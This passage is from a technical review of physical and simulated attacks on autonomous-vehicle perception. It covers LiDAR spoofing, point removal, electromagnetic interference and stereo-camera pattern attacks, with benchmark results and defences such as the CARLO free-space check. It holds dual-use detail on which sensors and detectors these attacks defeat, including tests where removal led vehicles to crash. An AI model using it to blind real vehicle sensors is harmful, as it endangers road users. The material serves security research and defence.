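Part of the trend has a simpler cause, which is that a detector early in training reports few cars of any kind and is especially likely to miss partly hidden or distant ones. As it learns to recognise these, it also starts to report the fragments that the attack copies as cars. In the toy model of a spoofed car, training raises the score for a car shape but leaves the weight on the physical violation unchanged, so more car-shaped spoofs succeed.

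This result comes from comparing stages of the same detector, so it may not hold between finished detectors with different designs. Both designs are also several years old.

### Nine newer detectors and replayed cars

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on injection and removal attacks, simulated by altering recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data. The benchmark has more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. Four of the detectors combine several successive point clouds, or frames, and one also uses camera images.

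To inject false vehicles, the researchers copied the points of real vehicles from Waymo and placed them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the victim's car. They simulated the sensor's beams, so a false point hides whatever lies behind it and disappears if a real object stands in front. Each false vehicle lasts up to 32 frames, about 3.2 seconds, and has 100 to 200 points in the easiest setting and 500 to 1,000 in the hardest. In one version it keeps pace with the victim's car, and in another it stays at a fixed place on the road and is 15 to 20 metres from the car only in the last frame.

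The table lists the detectors by accuracy, measured as mean average precision on unaltered Waymo data. The injection column gives the success rate for a false vehicle with 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place. The removal columns give the share of targeted vehicles that the detector missed when the attack covered a sector 20 or 60 degrees wide.

| Detector | Frames | Accuracy | Injection | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
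|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

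Injection fooled each detector in at least 32% of cases in this setting, including detectors based on convolutions, transformers and a Mamba network. The attack type therefore transfers across a wide range of designs. We can't tell from these rates whether the same false vehicles fooled different detectors. If CenterPoint's and MSF-8f's errors were independent, both would fail on 0.32 × 0.54, or 17%, of the false vehicles. If every vehicle that fooled CenterPoint also fooled MSF-8f, both would fail on 32%. The detectors all processed the same altered recordings, so counting joint failures would show how much their errors overlap.

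The details of the attack matter as much as the detector. When the false vehicle kept pace with the car, CenterPoint detected it 10% of the time in the hardest setting, instead of 32%. In that version, adding points barely changed CenterPoint's rate (11% in the easiest setting) but raised MSF-8f's from 14% to 39%.

A confidence threshold would not remove all the false vehicles, because most detectors gave at least a fifth of them scores above 0.7. PHiM was an exception when the false vehicles kept pace with the car, giving most of them scores below 0.4.

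The attack barely changes standard accuracy scores. MSF-8f's mean average precision fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, even though the model detected 54% of the false vehicles as real. The score averages over all objects, and each altered frame adds only one false object to a scene that may contain dozens of real ones.

### Why 85% and 54% cannot be compared

The two studies had no detectors in common and measured different things, so the lower rates do not show that newer detectors resist false cars better than the three older ones.

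Sun and colleagues counted any vehicle reported at the target location with a score above the detector's default threshold. Zhang and colleagues counted only boxes that overlapped closely with the false vehicle's true box. The overlap is the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, and it had to be at least 0.7. Suppose a detector reports a box of exactly the right size, 4.5 metres long, but one metre too far forward. The boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 5.5 metres, so the overlap is

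3.5 / 5.5 = 0.64

and the attack counts as a failure. Box size has a similar effect. If the box is in the right place but 15% too small in each dimension, the overlap is 0.85³, or 0.61. In both cases the driving system would still receive a report of a car that does not exist.

The distances also differed, at 5 to 8 metres in one study and mostly 15 to 20 metres in the other, which changes how unusual the false points are. The number of points falls with the square of distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres would return roughly 235 at 17.5 metres. This figure is approximate because Waymo uses another sensor, but false vehicles with 500 to 1,000 points clearly don't have the shortage of points that makes a fragment physically impossible.

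The false vehicles in the newer benchmark are mostly replayed objects, whereas Sun and colleagues' fragments are impossible combinations. Any accurate detector should accept a faithful copy of a car, so the success of these copies is weak evidence that the detectors share a gap in training. It is more puzzling that the detectors rejected or misplaced about half or more of the copies. The strict overlap rule and the partial hiding of some false vehicles behind real objects probably explain some of these cases.

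### Cars with no points left

To simulate the removal of a real vehicle, Zhang and colleagues deleted points in a sector centred on it. The share of points deleted comes from earlier hardware tests and depends on the sector's width. A wider sector covers more of the scene but leaves more points in place. The simulated attack also failed at random in some frames, and the researchers counted only the frames in which it worked.

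| Sector width | Points deleted in the sector | Vehicles missed, range over nine detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 68–90% |
| 20° | 100% | 94–100% |
| 30° | 99% | 79–97% |
| 40° | 98% | 79–97% |
| 50° | 90% | 51–77% |
| 60° | 90% | 50–77% |

At 20 degrees, where no LiDAR points in the sector survive, the detectors differ by only 6 percentage points. The spread grows to 18 percentage points when 1% of the LiDAR points survive and to about 27 when 10% do. A detector's architecture and training make little difference when it has no LiDAR points to process, but they affect whether it can use the ones that survive.

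The 10-degree sector doesn't fit a simple ranking by deleted points, probably because it is too narrow to cover many vehicles. A 4.5-metre car seen from the side spans more than 10 degrees when it is closer than about 26 metres, so parts of it remain outside the sector.

A learned weakness isn't needed to explain the near-total failure at 20 degrees in detectors that use a single LiDAR frame, because that frame contains nothing from which to place a box. The deleted sector differs from an empty road because the attack also removes the returns from the road and the background, so a separate check might detect the blank sector and warn the driving system. But most detectors have no output for "something may be here", so a missing box doesn't mean that they classified the sector as clear road.

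This explanation is incomplete for the other five detectors. LoGoNet also receives camera images, which the attack does not alter, yet it missed all the targeted vehicles at 20 degrees. Zhang and colleagues explain that it uses images mainly to enrich LiDAR features and does not check whether the two sensors agree. It therefore failed because of how it combines its inputs, since the camera evidence was still available.

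The four detectors that use several frames also have evidence from before the attack. CenterPoint-4f merges points from the current frame and the previous three. When the attack covered a 40-degree sector, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of the vehicles in the first attacked frame, although the previous three frames still contained them. Its miss rate reached about 90% when all four frames were affected, then fell to about 15% in the first clean frame, even though the other three frames still lacked the vehicles. The miss rate of PTT, which stores boxes from 32 frames, fell just as abruptly after the attack, from about 85% to about 10%.

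Zhang and colleagues conclude that all four detectors rely mostly on the current frame. This makes sense for untampered data, where the newest frame gives the most accurate position of a moving vehicle, but it leaves the detectors without much of the protection that memory could offer.

The overlap rule may exaggerate the effect. At ten frames per second, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves one metre between frames. If the detector places the box at the vehicle's last visible position, the overlap is 0.64, which is low enough for the vehicle to count as erased. For braking, a box one metre out of place would be much more useful than no box.

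### Vehicles that the detectors would have missed anyway

Detectors also miss vehicles when nobody attacks them. The benchmark counts a removal as successful whenever no box overlaps enough with the target, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step that subtracts ordinary misses. However, their plot of the failure rate over time starts at zero for CenterPoint-4f when all frames are clean. It is unclear from the stated formula whether this detector missed almost none of the targets without an attack or the plot treats clean frames differently.

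The correction would be simple. If a detector normally misses a share m of the targets and the observed rate is r, the share of detectable vehicles that the attack hid is

h = (r − m) / (1 − m)

At 60 degrees, r is 0.50 for PTT and 0.77 for CenterPoint. If we assume that PTT normally misses 10% of these vehicles and CenterPoint 20%, h would be 0.44 for PTT and 0.71 for CenterPoint. The difference between the detectors could therefore partly reflect how well they work without an attack. At 20 degrees the correction would hardly matter, because rates of 99% or 100% stay close to 100% for any plausible m.

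In most removal settings, fewer than a fifth of the vehicles that the detectors still found had a confidence score above 0.7. A driving system that required higher confidence would therefore miss more of them.

### Which points a detector needs

When some points survive, it matters which ones. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) maps the parts of a car that PointPillars and SECOND rely on. The method starts with all of a car's points gathered at one spot and moves them to their true positions in 25 steps. At each step, it calculates how strongly the detector's output responds to each point, then adds up these responses to get each point's contribution. Averaging over many cars gives one map of important regions for the whole class.

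They then divided the space around the sensor into frustums, here wedges one degree wide, and disturbed the wedges that the map marked as most important. For KITTI cars 5 to 8 metres away, disturbing 30 of these wedges hid every car from PointPillars. When they chose wedges at random, they had to disturb 50, which covered the whole region around the car. Deleting the points in a wedge had about the same effect as shifting them, so the result depends mainly on which evidence is lost.

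To test transfer, You et al. used the map from one detector to choose the wedges for an attack on the other. The table gives the share of cars hidden with 30 wedges.

| Map made on | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 88.1% | 97.6% |
| PointPillars | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Both | 95.3% | 99.4% |

You and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the maps identify weaknesses common to both detectors. However, the success rates depend more on which detector is attacked than on which one the map was made on. PointPillars misses nearly all the cars with either map, and the map made on PointPillars works better on SECOND than SECOND's own map does.

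Allowing attacks to disturb 30 wedges also leaves little room for the choice of map to matter. In a separate test on nuScenes, another driving dataset, attacks that disturbed 20 wedges in the middle of a car without using a map hid 73% to 78% of cars, compared with 97% for attacks that used one. A fair test of transfer would need to disturb only a few wedges, for example five, and compare the results with those from random wedges on the same target. This would better show whether the two detectors need the same points.

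The maps overlap, as expected. PointPillars relied most on one corner of the car, and SECOND on an L-shaped area along two edges. A LiDAR captures at most two sides of a car at a time, so its points often form an L, and any detector has to use evidence from there. The overlap supports the premise that models rely on similar cues, but the similarity comes from what the sensor can capture of a car, not from a gap in the training data.

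The same holds for an earlier method that used no map. In *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients*, You, Hau and colleagues (2024) shifted points only within an X-shaped region along the diagonals of a car's box. Shifting up to 400 points hid 91.7% of nearby cars from PointPillars. On PointRCNN, the X shape reduced detections about as much as shifting the same number of points anywhere in the box, and slightly more for cars closer than 15 metres. Like the sparse car shapes, the X was based on the general form of a car and did not use either detector's parameters.

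### Resisting one attack but not the other

Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors by their resistance to vehicle removal and to the injection of false vehicles, averaged over all settings. They found that the two rankings were nearly opposite, with an R² of 0.87, and concluded that stronger detectors withstand removal better but are more vulnerable to injection.

The sample of nine detectors is small, and the detectors are not independent. MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all start from boxes proposed by CenterPoint-4f, which is CenterPoint with more frames, so five of the nine points in the correlation belong to one family. If CenterPoint-4f proposes a box for a false vehicle, all three detectors built on it receive that box.

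The published rates suggest that the correlation is not just a difference between detectors that use one frame and those that use several. When each detector's rates are averaged over the six injection settings and the six removal settings, the detectors within each group that accept fewer false vehicles also miss more erased ones, except for one pair in each group. Among the one-frame detectors, CenterPoint accepts the fewest false vehicles and misses the most erased ones, followed by PHiM and then CenterFormer. This evidence is only suggestive because the groups have just five and four detectors.

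The number of frames explains the pattern better than accuracy does. DSVT and MSF-4f have almost the same accuracy, but in the hardest fixed-place setting DSVT detected 37% of the fake vehicles as real and MSF-4f detected 46%. PHiM and CenterPoint-4f are also about equally accurate, with rates of 33% and 45%. CenterPoint and its four-frame version give the cleanest comparison because they share the same basic design. The extra frames raised the injection rate from 32% to 45% and lowered the removal rate at 60 degrees from 77% to 59%.

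Both trends would appear if some detectors require less evidence than others. In the toy model, an empty spot scores −3. A detector that starts at −2 instead needs less evidence to report a car. A car-shaped spoof then scores 4 + w instead of 3 + w, so more spoofs succeed. A real car reduced to an odd blank patch scores −2 + w instead of −3 + w, so the detector misses fewer erased cars. Extra frames could have a similar effect, since several sparse frames together provide more points on a real car and also on a false one that stands still.

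Zhang and colleagues suspect that ground-truth sampling, a training routine that copies labelled objects from one scene into another, is another cause of the false vehicles. It could make detectors of many designs accept inserted cars, but it would not by itself explain why the same detectors find more of the cars an attacker has partly erased.

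## Measurements of the same attack on different sensors

The results on fake and erased cars come mostly from point clouds that researchers edited in software, assuming that a LiDAR would record the false points as planned. That depends on how the sensor times, codes and filters its laser pulses. For years, researchers tested the assumption almost only on the 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023) extended the measurements to nine LiDARs from seven makers and found that the VLP-16 is an exception.

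### One kind of attack on seven LiDARs

If an echo returns after a time Δt and c is the speed of light, the LiDAR records a distance of

r = c Δt / 2

A false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds late puts its point 1.5 metres too far away. To draw the shape of a car, an attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire each beam to within a few nanoseconds.

Sato and colleagues placed more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees of the VLP-16's data, drawing recognisable cars, people and letters. This was possible because the sensor fires one beam at a time in a fixed order. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames.

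An attacker who can inject 6,000 points, three times as many as a nearby car returns, can draw a complete car instead of a sparse fragment like those of Sun and colleagues. The false car then replays the returns of a real object instead of combining features that could not occur together, so even a detector without a weakness can report it.

The table gives results for the seven LiDARs on which the team counted points. The removal column gives results for a method that works without knowledge of the sensor's timing.

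| LiDAR | Feature that hinders spoofing | False points recorded | Chosen shape possible | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | yes | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | fires two beams at once | 9,711 | no | 8,778 |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203 | no | 4,108 |
| Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | no | about 19,200 |
| L515 | random timing | 321 | no | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | random timing, 32 beams at once, unusual wavelength | 28 | no | 28 |
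| XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113 | no | 113 |

The counts of false points do not rank the sensors by vulnerability. The researchers timed their pulses to match the two Velodyne models. They could not do this for the other five sensors, so they sent as many untimed pulses as possible and counted whatever each sensor recorded. The Horizon's 19,182 false points lay at random distances and formed no object.

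Cao and colleagues seem to have been only partly right to infer vulnerability from a similar design. The VLP-32c comes from the same maker and generation as the VLP-16, and an attacker can inject even more false points into it but cannot arrange them freely.

### Features that take control away from the attacker

Some LiDARs fire several beams at once. A spoofer's beam is wide enough to hit all their receivers, so the points from those beams all move to the same distance. On the VLP-32c, false points always appear in pairs, and on the OS1-32 they appear in vertical lines of 32. The attacker can still add points but cannot set each point's distance separately.

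With random timing, the sensor randomly varies the interval between pulses. An attacker who has observed one pulse cannot tell exactly when the next will leave, and the error in the guess becomes an error in distance. Sato and colleagues calculated that this distance error has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres for the Helios, 7.5 metres for the L515 and 26 metres for the Horizon. A false car becomes a blur about as long as a real car at 1.5 metres and loses its shape entirely at 26 metres.

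These distances are about twice what the measured intervals imply under the formula above. For the Helios, the standard deviation is about 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres. Sato and colleagues used the larger values in their tests on detectors, so their results may not accurately reflect how much protection these sensors have.

With pulse fingerprinting, the XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and apparently accepts an echo only if the gap between its two pulses matches the gap that was sent. Untimed false pulses matched only occasionally, which gave 113 points, or 2.1% of those in the affected region. Using more pulses would make a chance match less likely, but eye safety limits the total power of the light. Dividing that power among N pulses reduces the range to about 1/√N of the single-pulse range, so four pulses would roughly halve it.

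Makers introduced random timing and fingerprinting to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, and the protection against spoofing is a by-product. The OS1-32's resistance may be an accident of its wavelength, which is 865 nanometres, whereas the spoofer's laser, like those in most LiDARs, emitted at 905. Sato and colleagues attribute the count of 28 points to this mismatch, so the count doesn't show how well the OS1-32's random timing would protect it. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength, 860 nanometres, but has no filter to block light at other wavelengths, and the same spoofer erased most of its points.

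A relay attack worked better on the Leddar Pixell, a less common design that lights up a broad area at once instead of scanning it with narrow beams. When the researchers sent the sensor's own light back with a delay, a whole row of measurements moved far into the distance. On a scanning LiDAR, the same attack affects only the narrow range of directions from which the attacker can receive the beam.

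### Why removal carried over more widely

An attacker must give each point the right distance to inject an object, but can remove one with almost any wrong distance. Suppose each false pulse moves a point to a random distance between 0 and 150 metres. The point has a 1/150 (0.7%) chance of landing within half a metre of a chosen distance, and a 99.3% chance of landing more than half a metre from the object's true distance. Random timing therefore ruins the injection but hardly affects the removal. Untargeted attacks on image classifiers likewise transferred far more often than targeted ones.

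The L515 is an extreme case, recording 321 false points and losing about 206,000 real ones. It measures distances only up to 9 metres, so most randomly placed points probably fell outside its range and disappeared.

An older removal method erased 6,621 points on the VLP-16 but was not applicable to any of the five newer sensors in the table. It moves an object's points so close to the sensor that the sensor discards them as unreliable, which again requires precise timing. The method would fail on the XT32 for a second reason, because that sensor measures distances down to zero and has no such discard zone.

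In a physical test of the untimed method, Apollo's detector missed five real cars in front of the LiDAR for more than ten seconds. Sato and colleagues also simulated a car running Apollo at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan, with ten runs for each combination of sensor and starting distance. With the removal rates measured on the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios, the car crashed in every run if the attack began at 18 metres or more. With the XT32's rates, it did not crash in any of 70 attacked runs. Removal therefore transferred across two generations of sensors but failed on the XT32, the only one with a fingerprint strong enough to prevent it.

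### One detector design, five training datasets

Sato and colleagues then examined how detectors respond to what each sensor would record. They tested five designs trained on KITTI: PointPillars and SECOND, which the earlier experiments also used, and Part-A2, 3DSSD and PV-RCNN. They also tested versions of PointPillars trained on four other datasets, which comes closest to separating the effect of the training data from the effect of the design.

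The false car stood 0 to 14 metres ahead in a scene from KITTI. Its points included the errors calculated for each sensor. An attack counted as a success if a reported box overlapped the false car's position at all. The last column is the average for the five sensors with random timing, including the Pixell.

| Design | Training data | False car intact | Points scattered by random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
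| PointPillars | KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| SECOND | KITTI | 100% | 34% |
| Part-A2 | KITTI | 80% | 23% |
| 3DSSD | KITTI | 93% | 16% |
| PV-RCNN | KITTI | 97% | 21% |
| PointPillars | Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| PointPillars | nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| PointPillars | Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| PointPillars | Apollo | 88% | 10% |

For scattered points, the average varied between 16% and 34% when the design changed, and between 10% and 100% when the training data changed. Two models with the same design but different training data can therefore differ far more than two designs trained on the same recordings.

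None of the five datasets was made to include spoofed pulses, so all the models have the gap described in the second premise, and that gap cannot explain why one model accepts ten times as many scattered cars as another. The models probably differ in how much evidence they learned to require before reporting a car. Sato and colleagues found that the models trained on Lyft and nuScenes still reported the false car when only 10 of its points remained. A dataset with many labelled cars of only a few points could teach a model to do this, even though every recording in it is genuine.

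The intact false car fooled every model at least 80% of the time, as expected of a replayed object. The models' results diverge once the scatter makes the input unfamiliar, although according to the argument from gaps, the models should fail together on such inputs.

This comparison has several weaknesses. Sato and colleagues used ready-made models from three public code collections, so the versions of PointPillars may differ in settings and training routines as well as in data. All the scenes come from one KITTI scenario, which favours models trained on KITTI-like recordings in ways that are hard to predict. The published tables also don't show how often each model reports a car at the same spot without false points, and a model that often does so would appear highly vulnerable.

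The false car was also sometimes accepted more often when its points were more scattered. PointPillars trained on KITTI accepted it 2% of the time with the Helios's scatter of 1.5 metres, but 60% of the time with the Pixell's, which reaches 191 metres in either direction. This may be because extreme scatter thins the car out instead of blurring it. If 2,000 points are spread evenly over 382 metres, about 20 of them (1%) stay within 2 metres of their intended place. Those 20 may resemble a partly hidden car more than a dense blur does. They would also be enough for the model trained on nuScenes, which accepted the false car every time.

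For removal attacks, the order of the datasets was roughly reversed. The models trained on Waymo and Apollo data, which resisted injection best, missed erased cars more often than those trained on Lyft and nuScenes data. Zhang and colleagues later found the same trade-off among nine detectors of different designs. Here it appeared among models of the same design, which supports the explanation that some detectors require less evidence than others.

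Fingerprinting shows the same trade-off. In the simulations, limiting the attacker to 100 points reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average, but XT32-level fingerprinting reduced the success of removal by 63%. A detector can mistake 100 injected points for a car, but it can still easily detect a real car that has lost 100 of its 2,000 points. However, the injection result assumes that the attacker can choose where the 100 points land. On the actual XT32, the 113 false points came from untimed pulses, and the team did not show that these points could form a car.

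### Tests at driving speed

All these physical measurements used a stationary sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), repeated the attacks on a LiDAR mounted on a human-driven car passing at up to 60 km/h. They also developed a removal attack for sensors with fingerprinting. For this attack, the attacker must know roughly when the sensor scans the target.

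In stationary tests, the earlier attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the targeted region on the XT32 and on the AT128, another sensor with fingerprinting. The new version removed 96% on the XT32 and 100% on the AT128. On a third such sensor, the Livox Mid-360, the earlier attack was already sufficient. Knowing that a sensor has fingerprinting is therefore little help in predicting how well the feature protects it, and the XT32's good result from 2023 held only against the attack of that time.

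In the driving tests, the attackers tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h and in runs without an attack, with every successful attack counted as a miss.

| Distance | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
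| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

On the Horizon, the attack clearly worked at 20 to 40 metres, where the detector never missed the pedestrian without the attack. That range matters because Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, not counting the driver's reaction.

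At 20 to 40 metres, the attack had less effect on the AT128 than its success rates suggest, because the detector often missed the pedestrian anyway. At 20 to 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. At 30 to 40 metres, it missed 47% of the time without the attack, and correcting for those misses lowers the success rate from 87% to (0.87 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or 75%. The choice of detector may have contributed to these misses, since the Horizon ran with its maker's own detector and the AT128 with Apollo's general one. At 50 metres and beyond, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never did with it.

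The researchers injected a false wall into the VLP-32c, which recorded an average of 1,016 false points at 20 to 30 metres. The points move in pairs on this sensor, but this matters little for a wall because its neighbouring points lie at nearly the same distance anyway. Some false shapes can thus transfer to a sensor that does not allow free control of the points.

Finally, the team attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall. These speeds are too low to show what would happen in traffic. The vehicle's detector groups neighbouring points into clusters by distance and involves no training, so a gap in training data cannot explain why removing or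 adding points changed its output.

The same holds for software that locates a vehicle by matching successive scans geometrically. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) misled such software with false points.

### Interference with a LiDAR's electronics

Random timing and fingerprinting protect the optical measurement, but an attacker can also disturb the circuits behind it. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this with electromagnetic interference to five commercial LiDARs, three with rotating parts and two with tiny moving mirrors. Wires and circuit tracks inside a sensor act as unintended antennas, so a radio signal can add a false voltage to the real one.

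The researchers used interference in the receiving circuit to shift measured distances by up to 10 centimetres. A more controlled signal in the same circuit created false points, including more than 16,000 on the VLP-16. The researchers also made real points disappear, and on two models they shut the sensor down until someone restarted it by hand.

Removal and shutdown partly rely on the sensor's own protective mechanisms. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, power supply and motor, because a stalled motor could leave the laser pointing at one spot and injure someone's eyes. If a monitor reports a fault, the LiDAR may mark its measurements as invalid or switch off. False readings can trigger the same response. Jin and colleagues identified the temperature and voltage monitors and the motor's position encoder as new points of attack.

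An attacker who triggers a false fault does not need to predict a pulse or match a code, so random timing and fingerprinting should offer little protection. This is an inference from the mechanism and would need its own test. Such an attack could transfer between sensors because safety rules and good engineering lead manufacturers to include similar monitors.

A particular signal is less likely to transfer between sensor models, because how strongly a circuit picks up interference depends on the interference's frequency and on the length and shape of the wiring, which differ between models. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which LiDAR the vehicle carries and has already tested a similar one. The type of attack would then transfer between sensor models, but the attacker would have to work out the details for each. In either case, the attacker needs no access to the detector,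 because the false data are already in the point cloud when the detector receives it.

### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Stereo cameras offer the clearest case of a failure that learned and unlearned systems share. Such a camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same detail in both and measures how many pixels it has shifted. This shift, the disparity d, is larger for nearby objects. If f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the lenses, the depth Z is

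Z = f B / d

To find d for a detail at position x, the software compares a small patch of one picture with patches along the same row of the other. It calculates a matching cost C(x, d) for each possible shift and chooses the lowest. A pattern that repeats every s pixels defeats this comparison, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, because the patch matches equally well one or more periods away:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

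Suppose a stereo camera has focal length f = 700 pixels and baseline B = 0.12 metres, so f B = 84. A striped surface 7 metres away has a true disparity of 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 pixels all match about equally well. These shifts correspond to depths of 21, 10.5, 7, 5.25 and 4.2 metres, and the stripes alone do not show which is right.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated depth of real obstacles. They tested the attack on two standard matching algorithms that involve no training (block matching and semi-global block matching), three learned models (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and two commercial cameras (the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435). On the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer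 than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. When several shifts match almost equally well, tiny differences from these two steps can presumably determine which one is chosen. Neither step depends on a training set, and block matching has no training set from which striped surfaces could be missing.

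An earlier attack supports the same conclusion. *DoubleStar* (2021) reports simulations on the same two untrained algorithms and tests on three learned models, including PSMNet. The attack placed false patches in the two pictures so that the software matched them to each other and calculated a depth for an object that was not there. The patches differ from a repeating pattern, but both attacks cause false matches in methods that infer depth from matches.

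A model may misjudge the distance to a repeating pattern even when its training data included such patterns. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) quotes Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, as saying that the problem can also arise naturally, and gives the stripes on a fence as an example. Fences are common along ordinary roads, so training data may well include many of them.

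Training may still matter to the learned models. The matching cost of a single patch is ambiguous, but the whole picture usually contains cues that a model can use to resolve the ambiguity, such as the edges of a striped board, the ground beneath it or the size of the car it is attached to. *DepthVanish* reports an estimate of 7.1 metres for a patch with a simply repeated pattern 7 metres away, so the ambiguity does not always cause an error. This result may differ from those in *Illusion of Depth* because of the pattern's size, its spacing or the model. Identifying the reason would require testing the same patterns on the same models.

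Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe the learned models' weakness as similar to the algorithms', which is evidence of attack-type transfer. Single-input transfer would require one pattern to shift the depth in all the systems. The common cause is easier to identify here than in the LiDAR detectors because the algorithms make the error without any training, so matching alone is enough to produce it. The researchers therefore changed how the algorithms and models handle repeating patterns instead of only adding training examples.

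## Experiments that change the training or add physical checks

If detectors accept false cars because their training data contain none, adding false cars to the data should remove the weakness. Sun and colleagues tried this on PointPillars and PointRCNN, and it helped only a little. Two methods that didn't train the detectors on false cars worked much better.

### Retraining on false cars

Sun and colleagues simulated 100 new car fragments of 60 points each. They inserted two of these at random into every KITTI training scene, with nothing in front of them. The 3,712 scenes therefore contained about 7,400 false cars, and each fragment appeared about 74 times. They trained both detectors on the altered scenes, then attacked them with the 60-point fragments from their main experiment.

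| Detector | Attack success after ordinary training | Attack success after training with false cars |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 83.6% | 70.1% |
| PointRCNN | 88.3% | 79.7% |

The retraining stopped about one in six of the attacks that had worked on PointPillars and one in ten of those that had worked on PointRCNN. Both detectors also lost more than 10% of their accuracy on KITTI's "hard" category, which contains the most heavily hidden cars. Sun and colleagues conclude that these designs cannot learn occlusion correctly. They attribute the small drop in successful attacks to the detectors becoming worse at recognising real hidden cars.

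A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a detector uses only the points of a fragment and nothing around it, and that a share q of the training fragments with a given appearance belong to real cars. If the detector assigns such fragments a probability p of being a car, its average loss under the usual formula (cross-entropy) is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. In ordinary recordings q is 1. If the training data contain one false fragment for every two real ones, q falls to 0.67, and with two false fragments for every real one it falls to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports both real and false cars in the first case and neither in the second. Adding more false cars only changes the mixture. To tell the two apart, the detector has to use information from outside the fragment.

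The results fit a flaw in the design, but too few training examples could also have produced them. A hundred shapes with 60 points each may not be enough for a network to learn a rule about what stands in front of a car. If so, adding many more shapes should lower the attack's success while accuracy on real hidden cars recovers. If the design is the cause, adding shapes should keep lowering both. Sun and colleagues report results for only one number of false cars, so their test cannot separate these explanations.

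Not every attack creates a conflict between real and false examples. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) proposed adding altered examples to the training data to defend against rooftop objects that hide a car from the detector, in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*. They point out that people do carry furniture and sports equipment on their roofs. A car carrying a strange load is still correctly labelled as a car, so these examples do not contradict the ordinary recordings.

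The retraining test was also easy, because the fragments used in training and in the attack had the same number of points and were produced by similar methods. Image experiments give little reason to expect broader protection. Hein and colleagues trained their network on noise, which hardly changed its confidence on unfamiliar photographs. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks on fooling pictures, which helped the ImageNet network but not the digit network.

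Two existing defences designed for images did not solve the problem either when Sun and colleagues tested them on Apollo with 100 scenes. Feature squeezing, which smooths the input, did not remove the false cars. ME-Net, which reconstructs the input from an estimate of its overall structure, removed them but made Apollo miss real objects.

### Checking whether beams pass through a car

CARLO, the first of Sun and colleagues' own defences, leaves the detector unchanged and checks each box it reports. A beam stops at the first solid surface it meets, so every recorded point shows that the path from the sensor to that point is empty.

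CARLO's free-space check divides the space around a reported car into cells 25 centimetres wide. It marks every cell that a beam has crossed and calculates

f = crossed cells in the box / all cells in the box

The surface of a real car stops the beams, so f is low. If a van hides most of the car, the van stops the beams and f is still low. When an attacker places a fragment of 60 points in the open, most beams pass between the points and f is high. The check can distinguish a hidden car from a copy of its points in an open spot, which none of the three detectors could do.

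Tracing all these beams takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, which is too slow for use on every box. CARLO therefore starts with a faster check that only counts points. Among all points in the directions covered by the box, it calculates the share that lie behind it:

g = points behind the box / points in front of, inside and behind the box

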